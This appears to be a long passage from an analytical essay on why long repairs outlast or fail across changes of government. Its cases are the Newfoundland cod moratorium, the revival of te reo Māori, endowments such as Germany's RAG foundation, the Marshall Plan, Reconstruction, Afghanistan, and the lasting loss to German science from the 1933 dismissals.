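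How quickly a closed fishery recovers depends a good deal on the species. The biologist Jeffrey Hutchings reported in 2000 that many stocks of cod and related fish had recovered little or not at all as long as 15 years after a collapse. *Ecological vs. political time scales for expected outcomes to restoration*, a project description from the American environmental research centre SESYNC, notes that restoring a fished-out stock may take longer than a human lifespan even if fishing stops entirely.

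Every Canadian government until 2024 had to restrict cod fishing despite constant pressure to let the boats back. The federal government reopened a small inshore fishery in the late 1990s, closed it again in 2003, and allowed another small one from 2006. Government-funded income support and retraining, including a C$1.9 billion programme for Atlantic fishing communities, probably made the restrictions easier to bear. It probably also helped that snow crab and shrimp became abundant after the cod vanished, and many fishers made a good living from them.

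Many people who received help also suffered a loss that no recovery could reverse. Newfoundland and Labrador lost about a tenth of its population between the censuses of 1991 and 2001. Someone who was 40 when the fishery closed was 72 when the moratorium ended. Pols and Romijn propose measuring irreversibility against a human lifetime, and by that standard the closure was close to irreversible for that person, whether or not the fish recovered.

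#### The reopening of 2024

In June 2024 the government ended the moratorium and set a quota of 18,000 tonnes. In 2025 it raised the quota to 38,000 tonnes, still less than 5% of the 1968 catch.

Critics doubted that the stock had recovered enough. In 2023, government scientists had revised their model of the stock, using data going back to 1954. The new model put the danger threshold much lower. The cod moved from the "critical" category to the "cautious" one mainly because of this change, as there had been little recent growth. The revision had a scientific basis, since a longer record gives a better idea of what a stock can sustain. The Canadian Press later reported, from internal documents, that officials had advised the minister to keep the moratorium.

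The other dispute was about who would benefit. The decision gave small shares of the catch to Canadian offshore trawlers and foreign fleets. Inshore fishers had waited 30 years for the stock to return, and their union was among the strongest opponents of this plan. It blamed the offshore fleets for the original collapse and wanted the fish for coastal communities.

How long the repair took depends on which level counts as restored. The stock took about 32 years to recover enough to support a modest fishery, but its recovery to the level of the 1960s has barely begun. A government under pressure can, without admitting that it has given up, end a repair early by choosing the easier standard.

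The cod also had weaker protection than the ozone layer or Sellafield. No treaty or dedicated fund supported the moratorium, and a single minister could end it by announcing it. It lasted through three changes of governing party, mostly because for many years there were too few fish to be worth arguing over.

### Te reo Māori

Of these cases, the revival of te reo Māori is the most like recovering a skill. For much of the twentieth century, New Zealand's schools taught in English and often punished children for speaking Māori. After the Second World War, many Māori families moved to the cities, where fewer people used the language. A national survey in the 1970s found that most fluent speakers were middle-aged or older and that very few families were still raising children in it.

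The fluent Māori speakers who could pass on the language were growing old. In 1982, Māori communities opened the first kōhanga reo, or "language nest", a preschool where children spend the day with fluent speakers, many of them from their grandparents' generation. By 1993 there were more than 800, with about 14,500 children. The older speakers were the country's residual skill, the competence from which relearning can start. If the movement had waited another 25 years, most of them would have died, and teachers would have had to learn the language from books, recordings and the few speakers left.

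A language needs continuous effort because each new group of children has to learn it from the beginning. In this respect it is more fragile than a cleaned site or a refilled ozone layer. But its benefits appear early, unlike those of the other three repairs. A child can speak Māori after a year or two in a kōhanga reo, and parents and grandparents can hear the result at home.

Children who left the preschools for English-speaking schools soon began to lose the language, so in 1985 families opened the first kura kaupapa Māori, a primary school that teaches in Māori, without state funding. Parliament recognised such schools in 1989, and secondary schools followed as the children grew up. Families who had been through one stage demanded the next, so support for the repair grew as it went on, much as the Dutch subsidy gained defenders as solar panels spread.

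#### What changes of government did

New Zealand's leading party in government changed six times between 1982 and 2025, and both main parties built parts of the system for reviving the Māori language. A Labour government made Māori an official language in 1987 and created a commission to promote it. A National government passed a new Māori Language Act in 2016, which set up Te Mātāwai, a body that represents Māori tribes and organisations and directs language work in homes and communities. In 2019 a Labour-led government adopted a target of a million people speaking at least basic Māori by 2040.

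The National-led coalition that took office in 2023 reduced state support for the Māori language. It told most government departments to put their English names first and to communicate mainly in English. In 2024 it cut NZ$30 million from a programme that taught Māori to schoolteachers and spent the money on mathematics. In November 2025, parliament removed school boards' duty to give effect to the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown.

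These changes mainly affected the Māori language in the wider public service and in English-speaking schools. The kōhanga reo and kura kaupapa kept operating. One likely reason is that organised families would lose their children's schools if these closed, while few voters would notice that a teacher in an ordinary school had missed a language course. If so, parts of the same repair can have different probabilities of continuing, and the parts most at risk are those whose beneficiaries don't know they benefit.

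Slow neglect has done at least as much harm as open reversal. Attendance at kōhanga reo, the Māori-language preschools, fell after the early 1990s, even though no government had abolished them. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found in 2012 that government funding and regulation had put the preschools at a disadvantage.

In the 2023 census, 213,849 people said they could hold an everyday conversation in Māori, 15% more than in 2018. That is about 4% of the population and far short of a million. Among Māori, the share who could do so fell from 25% in 1996 to 21% in 2013, as older native speakers died and too few new learners replaced them. The language is in less danger than it was in 1982, but it has not regained its old place in most homes. Without the schools, it would probably have lost most of its speakers by now.

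### Devices that protect a long repair

None of the four repairs had every protection, and no protection was common to all four. The ozone layer had a treaty and an industry that could sell substitutes. Sellafield has a legal duty, a dedicated authority and a danger that nobody can ignore. Te reo Māori has families, schools and a statute. The cod had little protection other than the scarcity of fish to catch.

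Early benefits helped the language project and the Sellafield cleanup, where the benefits were avoided accidents. The ozone repair lasted without early benefits because it was cheap and undoing it would have taken effort. A repair seems most likely to be abandoned when it is expensive every year, brings no benefits for decades and can be stopped without immediate trouble. None of the four projects has all three features, which may be part of why they lasted.

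#### An endowment for permanent work

Germany has gone further than any of these countries in protecting the money for long-term repair. Coal mining in the Ruhr has lowered parts of the region by more than 20 metres. Pumps keep rivers and rainwater from flooding the sunken land, and other pumps keep salty mine water away from drinking water. Without them, about a fifth of the region would be under water, so they will have to run indefinitely.

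In 2007 the German federal government, the coal-mining states and the mining company RAG agreed to end subsidised coal mining by 2018. They created the RAG foundation to pay for the permanent work afterwards and gave it the company's profitable businesses, chiefly the chemicals producer Evonik. The last mine closed in December 2018, and since 2019 the foundation has paid about €300 million a year for pumping water. The arrangement has continued through two changes of the chancellor's party.

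The size of endowment needed for permanent work depends on the return. If the work costs C a year after inflation and the investments earn a real return of r, the fund needs

K = C/r

to last for ever. For €300 million a year, that is €10 billion at a return of 3%, €15 billion at 2% and €30 billion at 1%. If the cost grows by g a year faster than prices in general, the fund needs C/(r − g), so with a 3% return and 1% growth it would again need €15 billion.

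Because the foundation pays for the pumps, they don't depend on the annual parliamentary votes that make long repairs vulnerable, and a government that wanted to stop them would have to change the arrangement openly. This addresses time inconsistency, because the government that made the promise also handed over the means of keeping it. But it exposes the work to financial markets, and especially to the performance of one chemicals company. If the foundation runs short, the states of North Rhine-Westphalia and Saarland have to pay, with the federal government covering a third of the cost, and the pumps would again depend on annual budget decisions.

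Britain has a similar arrangement for some of its nuclear liabilities. The Nuclear Liabilities Fund, described in its *Empowering progress* (2025), exists to pay for decommissioning eight nuclear power stations. Unlike Sellafield's account, it holds real investments, but the government added about £10.7 billion in two years at the start of the 2020s because estimated costs had grown faster than the fund.

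#### When a duty and a fund are not enough

The United States stopped its project to bury nuclear waste permanently, even though it had a legal duty to deal with the waste and a large fund to pay for it. A 1982 law required the federal government to begin taking spent fuel from power stations by 1998, and electricity customers paid for this through a fee. In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for permanent burial. The government spent about $15 billion on the search for a site and the project. Nevada's politicians opposed it throughout. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project the following year.

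The fund still holds more than $40 billion, but it did not save the project because Congress has to approve each withdrawal. The money was reserved for nuclear waste but still depended on the annual budget. The RAG foundation controls its own assets, and this difference probably matters more than the size of either fund. Even so, a foundation could not have built a repository in a state that opposed it.

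An automatic source of money can also run out. The American Superfund programme cleans up polluted industrial sites, and taxes on oil and chemicals used to pay for much of its work. Those taxes expired at the end of 1995, and Congress slowed the programme without repealing it by not renewing them. The trust fund was nearly empty by 2003, and the number of sites completed each year fell sharply. Congress did not restore the tax on chemicals until 2021.

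Endowments suit work that a public body can buy. A school for bridge inspectors that cost 10 million a year would need about 330 million at a 3% return, and it could then keep its staff through several unfriendly governments. But the endowment could not ensure that young engineers enrolled or that the state hired them afterwards. The revival of te reo Māori depended on older speakers who gave their time and parents who wanted their children to learn. A fund could have helped these people, but it could not have replaced them.

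### How common slow recovery is

Long delays are normal in environmental repair. In *Time lags in environmental governance*, Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi (2025) reviewed 101 studies of time lags across many kinds of environmental problem. They added time to a common model of such problems so that they could separate delays in nature from delays in society. In that model, a driver such as demand for food creates a pressure such as fishing, which changes the state of the environment, affects people and leads to a response.

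Hocherman and colleagues found that problems specialists usually study separately have long ecosystem lags and similar causes of slow social response. A slow response can also lengthen the natural recovery. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and governments adopted the treaty 13 years later. Production continued in the meantime, and the chemicals that accumulated are part of the reason the Antarctic repair will take so long. If the same causes slow responses everywhere, a country should expect to begin most repairs late.

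Forests recover even more slowly than the ozone layer. Axelsson and Ilstedt (2026), in *Ecological Constraints on Tropical Forest Recovery Challenge the “Long-Term” Vision*, estimated that a restored tropical forest may need about 57 years to regain the density of large trees found in untouched forest. Its largest trees may need up to 144 years to match the largest there in size. The global biodiversity agreement they examined has targets for 2030 and a long-term vision for 2050, which is decades before the trees would recover by these estimates.

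People can plant a forest in a few years, but they must then protect it from felling for another 57, which is more than eleven five-year government terms. A single government can undo that protection, and trees take much longer to replace than to cut. In the model of interrupted repair, this is the case where a break destroys all the earlier work. Forests are therefore more like the cod than the ozone layer, although all three recover through natural growth or decay once people stop the damage.

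Slow recoveries also produce weak evidence of success. SESYNC's researchers point out that support for environmental management usually depends on results within a few months or years, but ecosystems' inertia and variability can hide any response for much longer. Rivers can go on releasing nutrients from their sediments for decades after farmers stop adding them, so a successful policy may look like a failure through several elections. Managers can partly avoid this by agreeing in advance to measure something that changes sooner, such as the amount of chlorine in the air or the number of children in a Māori language nest. Governments may then meet the early measure and neglect the goal, since a full language nest does not guarantee that families speak Māori at home.

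### The projects that are missing

The four repairs are a poor guide to how often long repairs succeed, because anyone looking for repairs that have run for decades will find only those that lasted. A cancelled programme stops publishing annual reports, its staff find other work, and after some years few people remember it.

The bias can be large. Suppose 1,000 repairs begin in the same year, each has a 75% chance of surviving each five-year term, and any that stop never resume. After 40 years, about 100 are left. If the chance is 95%, about 660 are left. A researcher who studies four survivors from either group will see only repairs that have outlasted eight terms, and cannot tell from them whether most repairs last or only one in ten.

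The same problem affects conclusions about what kept the work going. The Sellafield cleanup is a legal duty and is still running, but the American plan for nuclear waste was also a legal duty, and it stopped. To find out how much a duty, fund or treaty helps, researchers would have to compare repairs that had one with repairs that did not, including the failures. They could list every long repair that governments announced in a given decade and follow each one. Berry, Burden and Howell did something like this for American programmes, but nobody seems to have done it for repairs.

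These cases show that a repair can outlast several governments and a generation, so failure is not certain when restoration takes longer than either horizon. This rules out the strictest reading of the horizon test, but the cases cannot refute the weaker claim that such long repairs usually fail.

The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro provides a small sample that avoids part of the bias, because diplomats chose its problems before anyone knew how the agreements would turn out. The summit produced or prepared agreements on climate change, biodiversity, desertification and forests. Sprinz and Tørstad observe that none of these four problems appears to have been resolved more than 30 years later, and name the ozone layer as a possible partial exception among global environmental policies. The four are harder to solve than most repair problems, since they involve nearly every country and much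 larger economic interests than CFCs did. Governments have not formally abandoned any of them, and still meet regularly under the conventions on climate change, biodiversity and desertification.

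## Three postwar reconstruction programmes and the elections they had to survive

Postwar reconstructions tend to be remembered even when they fail, so they help test lessons drawn from long repairs that happened to survive. The US federal government led three of the best-known: Reconstruction in the American South after the Civil War, the Marshall Plan in Western Europe after the Second World War, and the rebuilding of Afghanistan after 2001. All three depended on Congress and the president, so they faced elections at similar intervals, but they needed very different amounts of time.

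| | Marshall Plan | Reconstruction | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Revive production and trade | Reunite the country and make freed slaves equal citizens | Build a stable democracy |
| Planned length | 4¼ years | No agreed end | No agreed end |
| Actual length | About 4 years | 12 years | Almost 20 years |
| Who paid | US taxpayers, though Europeans financed most of their own investment | Federal taxpayers for the army and relief, southern taxpayers for schools | Foreign donors, mainly the United States |
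| Who voted on it | Congress, every year | Congress, and voters in the North and South | Congress, every year |
| What remained | Growing economies and European institutions | Constitutional amendments, schools and colleges | Buildings, equipment and trained people, under a Taliban government |

### The Marshall Plan

In June 1947, George Marshall, the US secretary of state, offered American help if European governments would agree on a joint recovery plan. Sixteen countries proposed a four-year programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018) describes how unpromising American politics looked. Americans had already paid for about $11 billion of relief to Europe since the war, and wanted tax cuts. President Harry Truman, a Democrat, faced a Republican Congress and an election in November 1948 that politicians in both parties thought he could lose. Opponents warned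 that the plan would cost $129 for every person in the country.

Truman responded by involving his opponents from the start. Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, did much to shape the bill, and more than 200 members of Congress visited Europe to see conditions there. Officials and a citizens' committee campaigned for the Marshall Plan across the country. In early autumn 1947, half of Americans had heard of the plan, and many of those were against it. By December, two-thirds had heard of it and 17% opposed it. A communist coup in Czechoslovakia shortly before the debate also helped the bill. The Senate passed it by 69 votes to 17 and the House by 329 to 74.

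Congress assigned the Marshall Plan to a new agency outside the State Department, and Truman appointed a Republican businessman, Paul Hoffman, to run it. The plan would therefore probably have survived a Republican victory in November 1948. Truman's win left this untested, but the arrangement illustrates how sharing power can protect a policy investment.

Congress authorised spending one year at a time rather than committing to all four years, so it had to renew the plan three times. The money available fell from $6.2 billion in the first 15 months to $4.1 billion in the next year and $2.3 billion in the year after that. If each renewal had a 95% chance of passing, the plan had an 86% chance of getting all three. At the same odds, a programme that needed 19 renewals, roughly as many as Afghanistan's, would have a 38% chance of getting them all.

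The plan also had a fixed end date, 30 June 1952. Eichengreen (2010), in *Lessons from the Marshall Plan*, calls it "self-extinguishing" and notes that influential politicians such as Senator Robert Taft insisted on this because they feared permanent entanglement in Europe. The deadline gave the recipients a reason to plan for life without aid. The agency closed about six months early, and a new body that also handled military aid took over its work.

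The Marshall Plan strictly fails the electoral version of the horizon test, because Truman signed it in April 1948, seven months before an election, and the aid was due to last more than four years. It still loosely fitted its politics, because it was due to end before the 1952 presidential election, so at most one presidential election could interrupt it. Each year's food, fuel and machinery also gave its supporters something to point to at the next vote.

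#### How much the aid achieved

Between 1948 and 1951, the United States transferred about $13 billion to Europe. Industrial production in the recipient countries rose from 87% of its pre-war level in 1947 to 135% in 1951, and Western Europe then grew quickly for decades. However, Eichengreen gives several reasons to doubt that the aid caused most of this growth. The 1947 figure was low largely because of Germany, where production in the western zones was at 34% of its 1938 level, partly because the occupying powers limited the output of steel and other strategic industries. Without Germany, production in the recipient countries was already at 105% of its pre-war level in 1947. The aid was about 2% of the recipients' combined GDP, and Europeans financed the great majority of investment from their own savings.

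A small amount of aid can matter if it relieves a shortage that is holding back an economy. *Analyzing the Marshall Plan* (2014) reports that the British official Oliver Franks could easily see how 2% of national income could be crucial. He agreed with Dean Acheson, a later US secretary of state, that nations live within narrow economic margins. The cotton industry supports this view, since Europe grew little cotton and mills needed dollars to import it. But Eichengreen notes that such shortages were severe in only a minority of industries.

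Eichengreen thinks the political effects were at least as important. The United States required the recipients to cooperate, which made it easier for Germany's neighbours to accept a revival of German industry. It also required governments to balance their budgets and remove price controls, and the aid reduced the spending cuts they had to make. The plan's exact contribution will remain uncertain because we can't observe what would have happened without it.

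More important for the horizon test, most of the repair did not depend on Congress. Eichengreen ranks Europe's institutional capacity as the most important ingredient of the plan's success. Europe had lost factories and housing, but it still had trained workers, established property rights and working legal systems. Four years of American support were enough because Europeans could do the rest themselves.

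### Reconstruction in the American South

After the Civil War ended in 1865, Reconstruction aimed to bring the defeated southern states back into the Union, which took about five years, and to secure the rights of four million people who had just left slavery. The second aim was a repair only in a loose sense, because the South had never had equal citizenship to restore.

Congress set up the Freedmen's Bureau within the War Department in March 1865, for the rest of the war and one year after. *Reconstruction in Mississippi, 1865-1876* (Phillips, 2006) describes how the Bureau distributed food, clothing and fuel, gave freed people legal help and helped to found many of the state's first public schools. It never had more than about 900 agents for the whole South. Congress extended it over President Andrew Johnson's veto in 1866, but ended most of its work after 1868 and closed it in 1872. Congress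 had originally given it a term suited to emergency relief, although its work included building a school system and protecting people from their former owners.

White Mississippians had meanwhile shown that they would recreate slavery as far as possible if the federal government left them alone. In November 1865, the state legislature passed "Black Codes" that required Black people to get a special licence to own a gun or preach, and made Black children work as "apprentices", usually for their former masters. Congress responded in 1867 by putting most of the South under military supervision and giving Black men the vote. At least 226 Black Mississippians later held public office, and two represented the state in the US Senate.

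#### How northern elections ended it

Reconstruction depended on northern voters who gained little from it directly. A financial panic in September 1873 started a depression that lasted for most of the decade, and unemployment and currency soon mattered more to many of those voters than the rights of people in Mississippi. In the 1874 congressional elections, the Republicans lost more than 90 seats and their majority in the House. The Democrats who replaced them did not want to pay for more federal intervention in the South.

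Phillips describes how armed white supremacist patrols kept Black voters at home in Vicksburg, Mississippi, after which Democrats replaced every Republican in office there. Democrats took control of the whole state in 1875 by similar means. In Yazoo County, which had a Black majority, Republicans received seven votes.

The governor had asked President Ulysses Grant for troops before the election. Grant's attorney general replied that the public was tired of the yearly outbreaks of violence in the South. John R. Lynch, a Black congressman from Mississippi, later wrote that Grant admitted he had held back because Ohio Republicans warned him that sending troops would cost the party their state's election that October. If Lynch's account is accurate, Grant gave up Mississippi to protect his party in Ohio, where its candidate, Rutherford Hayes, narrowly won a few weeks later.

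Hayes ran for president in 1876. The result depended on disputed returns from three southern states, and a special commission awarded him the presidency by a single electoral vote. In April 1877, Hayes ordered the soldiers guarding the last Republican state governments in the South back to their barracks, and those governments fell.

#### Voter registration in Mississippi

Registration figures track one part of the loss over a century. In 1867, the army registered about 60,000 Black men in Mississippi, roughly two-thirds of those old enough to vote. A new state constitution in 1890 introduced a poll tax and required voters to read a section of the constitution or explain it to an official's satisfaction. By 1892, fewer than 9,000 Black men were on the rolls. The US Commission on Civil Rights reported in 1968 that Black registration in the state rose from 6.7% just before the Voting Rights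 Act of 1965 to 59.8% by 1967.

| Year | Share of eligible-age Black Mississippians registered to vote |
|---|---|
| 1867 | 67% (men only) |
| 1892 | 6% (men only) |
| 1964 | 7% |
| 1967 | 60% |

These figures are a problem for the horizon test. Once the federal government suspended the literacy tests and sent its own registrars, registration came close to its 1867 level in about two years. That is shorter than a presidential term, so the loss would have counted as reversible under the test. Even if the repair is dated from the first modern Civil Rights Act in 1957, it took ten years, still well within a generation. Yet the loss lasted about 75 years after the new constitution, long enough for three generations to grow up under it.

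The delay was the long wait for someone with enough power to begin the repair. Disfranchisement took the vote from the people who would have demanded their rights back, and southern senators blocked federal laws for decades. A loss that takes power away from the people who want it repaired can therefore be irreversible in practice, even if the repair itself would be quick. R > H cannot detect such a case because R is counted only from the start of the work.

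Reconstruction still left something for later repair to build on. The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny the vote because of race, stayed in the Constitution while southern states evaded it, and Congress later used it as the legal basis for the Voting Rights Act. Phillips quotes the historian Eric Foner's judgement that the Bureau's schools helped lay the foundation for public education in the South.

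### Afghanistan

In 2008, Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to oversee American spending there. SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn* (2021) described the result as "20 one-year reconstruction efforts, rather than one 20-year effort", at a cost of $145 billion. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), published shortly before the office closed, gives a total of $148.2 billion including aid after the withdrawal. This was more than the United States spent on the Marshall Plan, even after adjusting for inflation.

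Nobody had planned for the reconstruction of Afghanistan to take 20 years or cost anything like as much as it did. In January 2002, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) drafted a plan to help rebuild the country for $1.8 billion over ten years. An officer who helped design the Afghan army told the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) that American troops expected to leave by 2004, so there was little time to train more than a small force.

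The first major project was a road from Kabul to Kandahar, which the White House told USAID to build over the objections of the agency's head. Officials wanted it finished before the American and Afghan presidential elections of 2004, and accepted lower quality to meet that deadline. USAID paid for the road partly by cutting its programmes for agriculture and government. Voters could see a road, while better-trained civil servants might have taken ten years to make a noticeable difference.

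Short deadlines later led to too much spending instead of too little. In December 2009, President Barack Obama sent more troops and civilians to Afghanistan but limited the increase to 18 months. American reconstruction spending in 2010 exceeded Afghanistan's GDP, whereas Marshall aid was about 2% of GDP in Europe. Estimates of how much aid a country can absorb before the aid does more harm than good range from 15% to 45% of GDP. USAID's guidance was that one manager should oversee about $10 million of grants, but some oversaw as much as $100 million. Officials found it easier to measure money spent than institutions built, and corrupt Afghans learned that the money would keep coming whatever they did with it.

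By 2014, spending had fallen to about 40% of its peak. The International Monetary Fund estimated that all the jobs created during the surge had disappeared by 2016.

#### Staff who kept starting again

American officials and soldiers usually stayed in Afghanistan for less than a year. They left soon after learning the job, and their successors often repeated their mistakes. In 2013, a newly arrived team requested $195.2 million in military trucks without knowing that the White House had already approved an identical request from the previous team. The new team bought the trucks anyway, although the Afghan government did not need them.

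In the model of interrupted repair, a break can cause decay. Staff rotation caused the same kind of decay even while the same government was in office and still paying. SIGAR's *Staffing the Mission* (2024) cautions, however, that even the best staff cannot make up for goals that may be unachievable.

The United States had also let its own skills in this work decline. After the Vietnam War, the army disbanded most of its active civil affairs units, which work with local governments and civilians, and USAID gradually cut its worldwide staff by 83%. Policymakers did not expect to attempt anything similar again. When the army ran short of civil affairs teams in 2009, it retrained chemical warfare units with four weeks of PowerPoint lessons. Some of these teams' project proposals mentioned "sheikhs", and one senior officer took this as a sign that they had been copied from Iraq.

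#### Continuing without planning

Afghanistan's reconstruction lasted through three changes of the US president's party, and Congress funded it every year. By the usual measure, it had a high probability of continuing. But it lacked a long planning horizon, because in most years officials acted as if they would soon leave.

The aid also suffered from time inconsistency. American officials threatened to withhold money unless the Afghan government reduced corruption, but they feared that carrying out the threat would bring the government down. Afghan officials knew this, and SIGAR found that they defied the threats.

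When American forces withdrew in 2021, the Afghan government collapsed within days. The Taliban captured the first provincial capital on 6 August, and President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August. The Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), reported that international humanitarian aid to the country fell from $3.27 billion in 2022 to $994.8 million in 2025, and that the United States had stopped funding humanitarian services there altogether.

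### Short horizons or local opposition

Violence and local opposition could explain both failures, even if electoral horizons played no part. Western European governments asked for Marshall aid and helped to design it. But many white Mississippians and the Taliban fought to stop what the federal government was doing, and more patience in Washington would not have changed their aims.

This explanation is convincing for much of what happened in Afghanistan. SIGAR calls the absence of violence a critical precondition for everything American officials attempted. The Afghan state also had little legitimacy, and only about 10% of eligible voters took part in the 2019 presidential election. Many of the former officials SIGAR interviewed for its closing report thought success had been unlikely for years before the collapse, and several doubted it had ever been possible.

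Former officials and scholars disagreed about whether staying longer in Afghanistan would have helped. James Mattis, a former defence secretary, wanted a slow withdrawal over a "generational timeline", and former ambassador Ronald Neumann said the United States had not lost but had run out of political will. Carter Malkasian, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw very little evidence that Afghan forces would have succeeded if the Americans had stayed. Jacqueline Hazelton, a former professor at the US Naval War College, argued that more of the same would only have made things worse. All spoke with hindsight, and some had past decisions to defend, but the speed of the collapse after 20 years of support favours the pessimists.

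Short horizons did cause some of the opposition. American commanders wanted quick results against terrorists, so they worked with warlords who were already in place. SIGAR quotes the British general Nick Carter as saying that the governor of Kandahar had his rivals attacked by calling them Taliban, which drove people towards the insurgency. With a longer horizon, commanders might have preferred less brutal allies, even if they took longer to get results. It would not have prevented some other early mistakes, such as excluding the Taliban from the 2001 conference on Afghanistan's future, since at the time they seemed to have lost the war.

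Political will explains more in Mississippi, because federal force worked there when presidents used it. Prosecutions and troops had largely broken the Ku Klux Klan across the South by 1872, but in 1875 Grant refused to send soldiers to protect Mississippi's election. The rise in Black voter registration after 1965 also suggests that white opposition could not withstand determined enforcement. But the two periods are not fully comparable. By the 1960s Black southerners had built a mass movement, and millions of Black voters lived in northern states, where both parties wanted their support.

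A programme's horizon also affects its opponents, because those who live in a place can wait for outsiders to leave. The horizon test does not account for this patience. In 1865, an official of the Freedmen's Bureau heard white Mississippians boast about what would happen to Black people once local whites regained power, which they did ten years later. A published end date encouraged European governments to prepare for the end of Marshall aid, but Obama's deadline let the Taliban estimate roughly how long they had to hold out.

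Bosnia is a useful comparison because its reconstruction was also short and also followed a civil war. Donors spent $4.4 billion there between 1995 and 1999, and the World Bank found that they had restored roads, power, water and schools to near their pre-war standard. SIGAR points out that Bosnia had a peace settlement, at least three times Afghanistan's literacy rate and five times its income per person. It also had 19 times as many foreign troops per head. Bosnia and Western Europe both had peace, existing skills and a short programme, while Afghanistan had none of these, so these cases cannot show how much each factor mattered.

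The three programmes suggest that reconstruction can be short when people already know how to do most of the work. SIGAR stresses that the United States was often trying to create kinds of institutions that Afghanistan had never had. A country rebuilding its bridge inspectorate would be unlikely to face an armed insurgency, so Afghanistan and Mississippi probably exaggerate the danger to that kind of repair. If the country started while experienced inspectors could still teach, it would be more like Europe in 1947, but once they had all retired or died, it would have to create the skill again. This difference may explain why Germany's bombed cities recovered so much faster than its science.

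## How long lost expertise and changed attitudes took to recover in Germany

Between 1933 and 1945, German universities lost scientists to Nazi persecution and buildings to Allied bombs. Some departments lost mainly scientists and others mainly buildings, for reasons that had little to do with how well their research was going. Economists call this a natural experiment, because events outside the researchers' control split similar groups much as a lottery would. The division of Germany after the war was another natural experiment. People who had shared one political system lived under two different ones for 45 years, until reunification brought them under one again.

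Researchers have used the first experiment to compare how long losses of expertise and losses of buildings last, and the second to estimate how long attitudes outlive the regime that formed them.

### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

On 7 April 1933, about two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included university scientists. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. By 1940, universities in Germany and annexed Austria had dismissed 15% of their physicists, 14% of their chemists and 19% of their mathematicians.

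In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2012) used the variation in these losses between universities. Göttingen lost ten of its 16 mathematicians and eight of its 20 physicists, but the war left its science buildings undamaged. Münster kept all its scientists in these subjects, but bombs destroyed all its physics and chemistry facilities.

Dismissals depended on people's ancestry and politics, not on a department's prospects. Bombing within a city was close to random. The Allies never listed universities as targets, and in 1941 only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination. At the University of Berlin, bombs destroyed 65% of the chemists' facilities but only 10% of the physicists'.

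Waldinger used a directory of German academics to list the staff of 105 physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in each of seven years between 1926 and 1980. He measured each department's output by counting the papers its members published in leading journals over the five years around each of those dates. To assess damage, he used reports in university archives that bombed departments had written to get money and materials for rebuilding.

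A regression then compared each department with its own past, controlling for permanent differences between departments, such as prestige, and for changes that affected all departments in the same year. For each year, it estimated how much further output fell in departments that had lost more scientists or more of their buildings. If a loss stops mattering, its estimated effect should shrink to zero in later years.

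The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much departments in the same subject differed from one another. The average department had about ten scientists in 1931, so a 10% loss meant losing about one person.

| | Scientists | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run fall in output after a 10% loss | 0.21 standard deviations | 0.05 standard deviations |
| Recovery | Not by 1980, when the data end | By 1961 |
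| Papers lost in all affected departments | 33.5% (1933–1980) | 5.7% (1944–1980) |

These figures come from the 2012 working paper. The published version, *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), rounds the first to 0.2 and keeps the second at 0.05. The recovery date of 1961 depends on the measure of damage. When Waldinger used a second record of the destruction to correct for errors in the first, bombed departments were still behind in 1961 and had caught up by 1970.

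Neither repair could begin until the Nazi government fell in 1945. From then, the bombed departments needed at most 16 years to recover by the main estimate and at most 25 by the more cautious one. That is longer than any electoral horizon but no longer than a generation. The departments that had lost scientists were still behind after 35 years, so their loss counts as practically irreversible under both versions of the horizon test.

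### The lasting fall in the quality of hires

Between 1933 and 1980, the departments where scientists were dismissed published an estimated 9,576 fewer papers in leading journals than they would have without the dismissals. The dismissed scientists themselves wrote 1,181 such papers in that period. About seven-eighths of the loss was therefore work that other people would have done in those departments.

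Until 1970, the departments were smaller than they would otherwise have been, but size does not fully explain their lower output, because they still published less in 1980, after they had regained their size. Waldinger's earlier work also found no decline in productivity among the scientists who stayed behind, even those who had lost eminent colleagues.

Each dismissal lowered the average quality of a department's new hires, measured by the citations they received over their careers, by 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations. This effect was still present in 1980. Losing a leading scientist had a larger effect on both the quality of new hires and the department's output. The loss of someone from the top 5% reduced long-run output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for a dismissed scientist of any rank.

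At Göttingen, for example, the mathematician David Hilbert had helped to attract the physicist Max Born, who then used his influence to bring in another physicist, James Franck. Göttingen lost both Born and Franck in 1933, and with them the people who would have recognised and attracted other scientists of their calibre. A Progress Forum post about the study, which shares the title *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, retells a story in which a Nazi official later asked Hilbert how mathematics was doing at Göttingen without its Jews, and Hilbert replied that there was no mathematics there anymore.

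The loss was also passed on through training. Departments where staff had been dismissed produced weaker doctoral students after 1933, and German universities often hired their own graduates. Among mathematicians who earned doctorates between 1912 and 1940 and went on to a German university post, almost 20% returned to the university where they had studied. A department that appoints weaker graduates then relies on them to teach and choose the next generation.

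This makes it hard for outsiders to measure how much skill remains. By 1980, a ministry that counted filled posts would have concluded that these departments had recovered.

### How comparable the two losses were

In the short run, losing a tenth of the scientists did about four times as much harm as losing a tenth of the buildings, though that ratio probably exaggerates the difference. The dismissed scientists were much better than average. In physics, the 15% who lost their posts had received 64% of the citations to papers published before 1933. Universities could also lend a bombed department rooms elsewhere, but they could not replace dismissed physicists with staff from other departments. When Waldinger measured damage across all of a university's science departments together, the effect of 10% destruction roughly doubled, to 0.11.

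The long-run difference is more secure, but the two losses were treated differently. Post-war reconstruction targeted the bombed departments. Bonn, Karlsruhe and Hannover required students to give up to 1,000 hours of labour, and most universities had finished rebuilding by the end of the 1950s. The economy had also received Marshall Plan aid. Waldinger describes no similar effort to restore the departments that had lost people. The 35 years are therefore a measure of how long a loss of expertise can last when universities fill vacancies in the usual way, and a determined effort to repair it might have been quicker.

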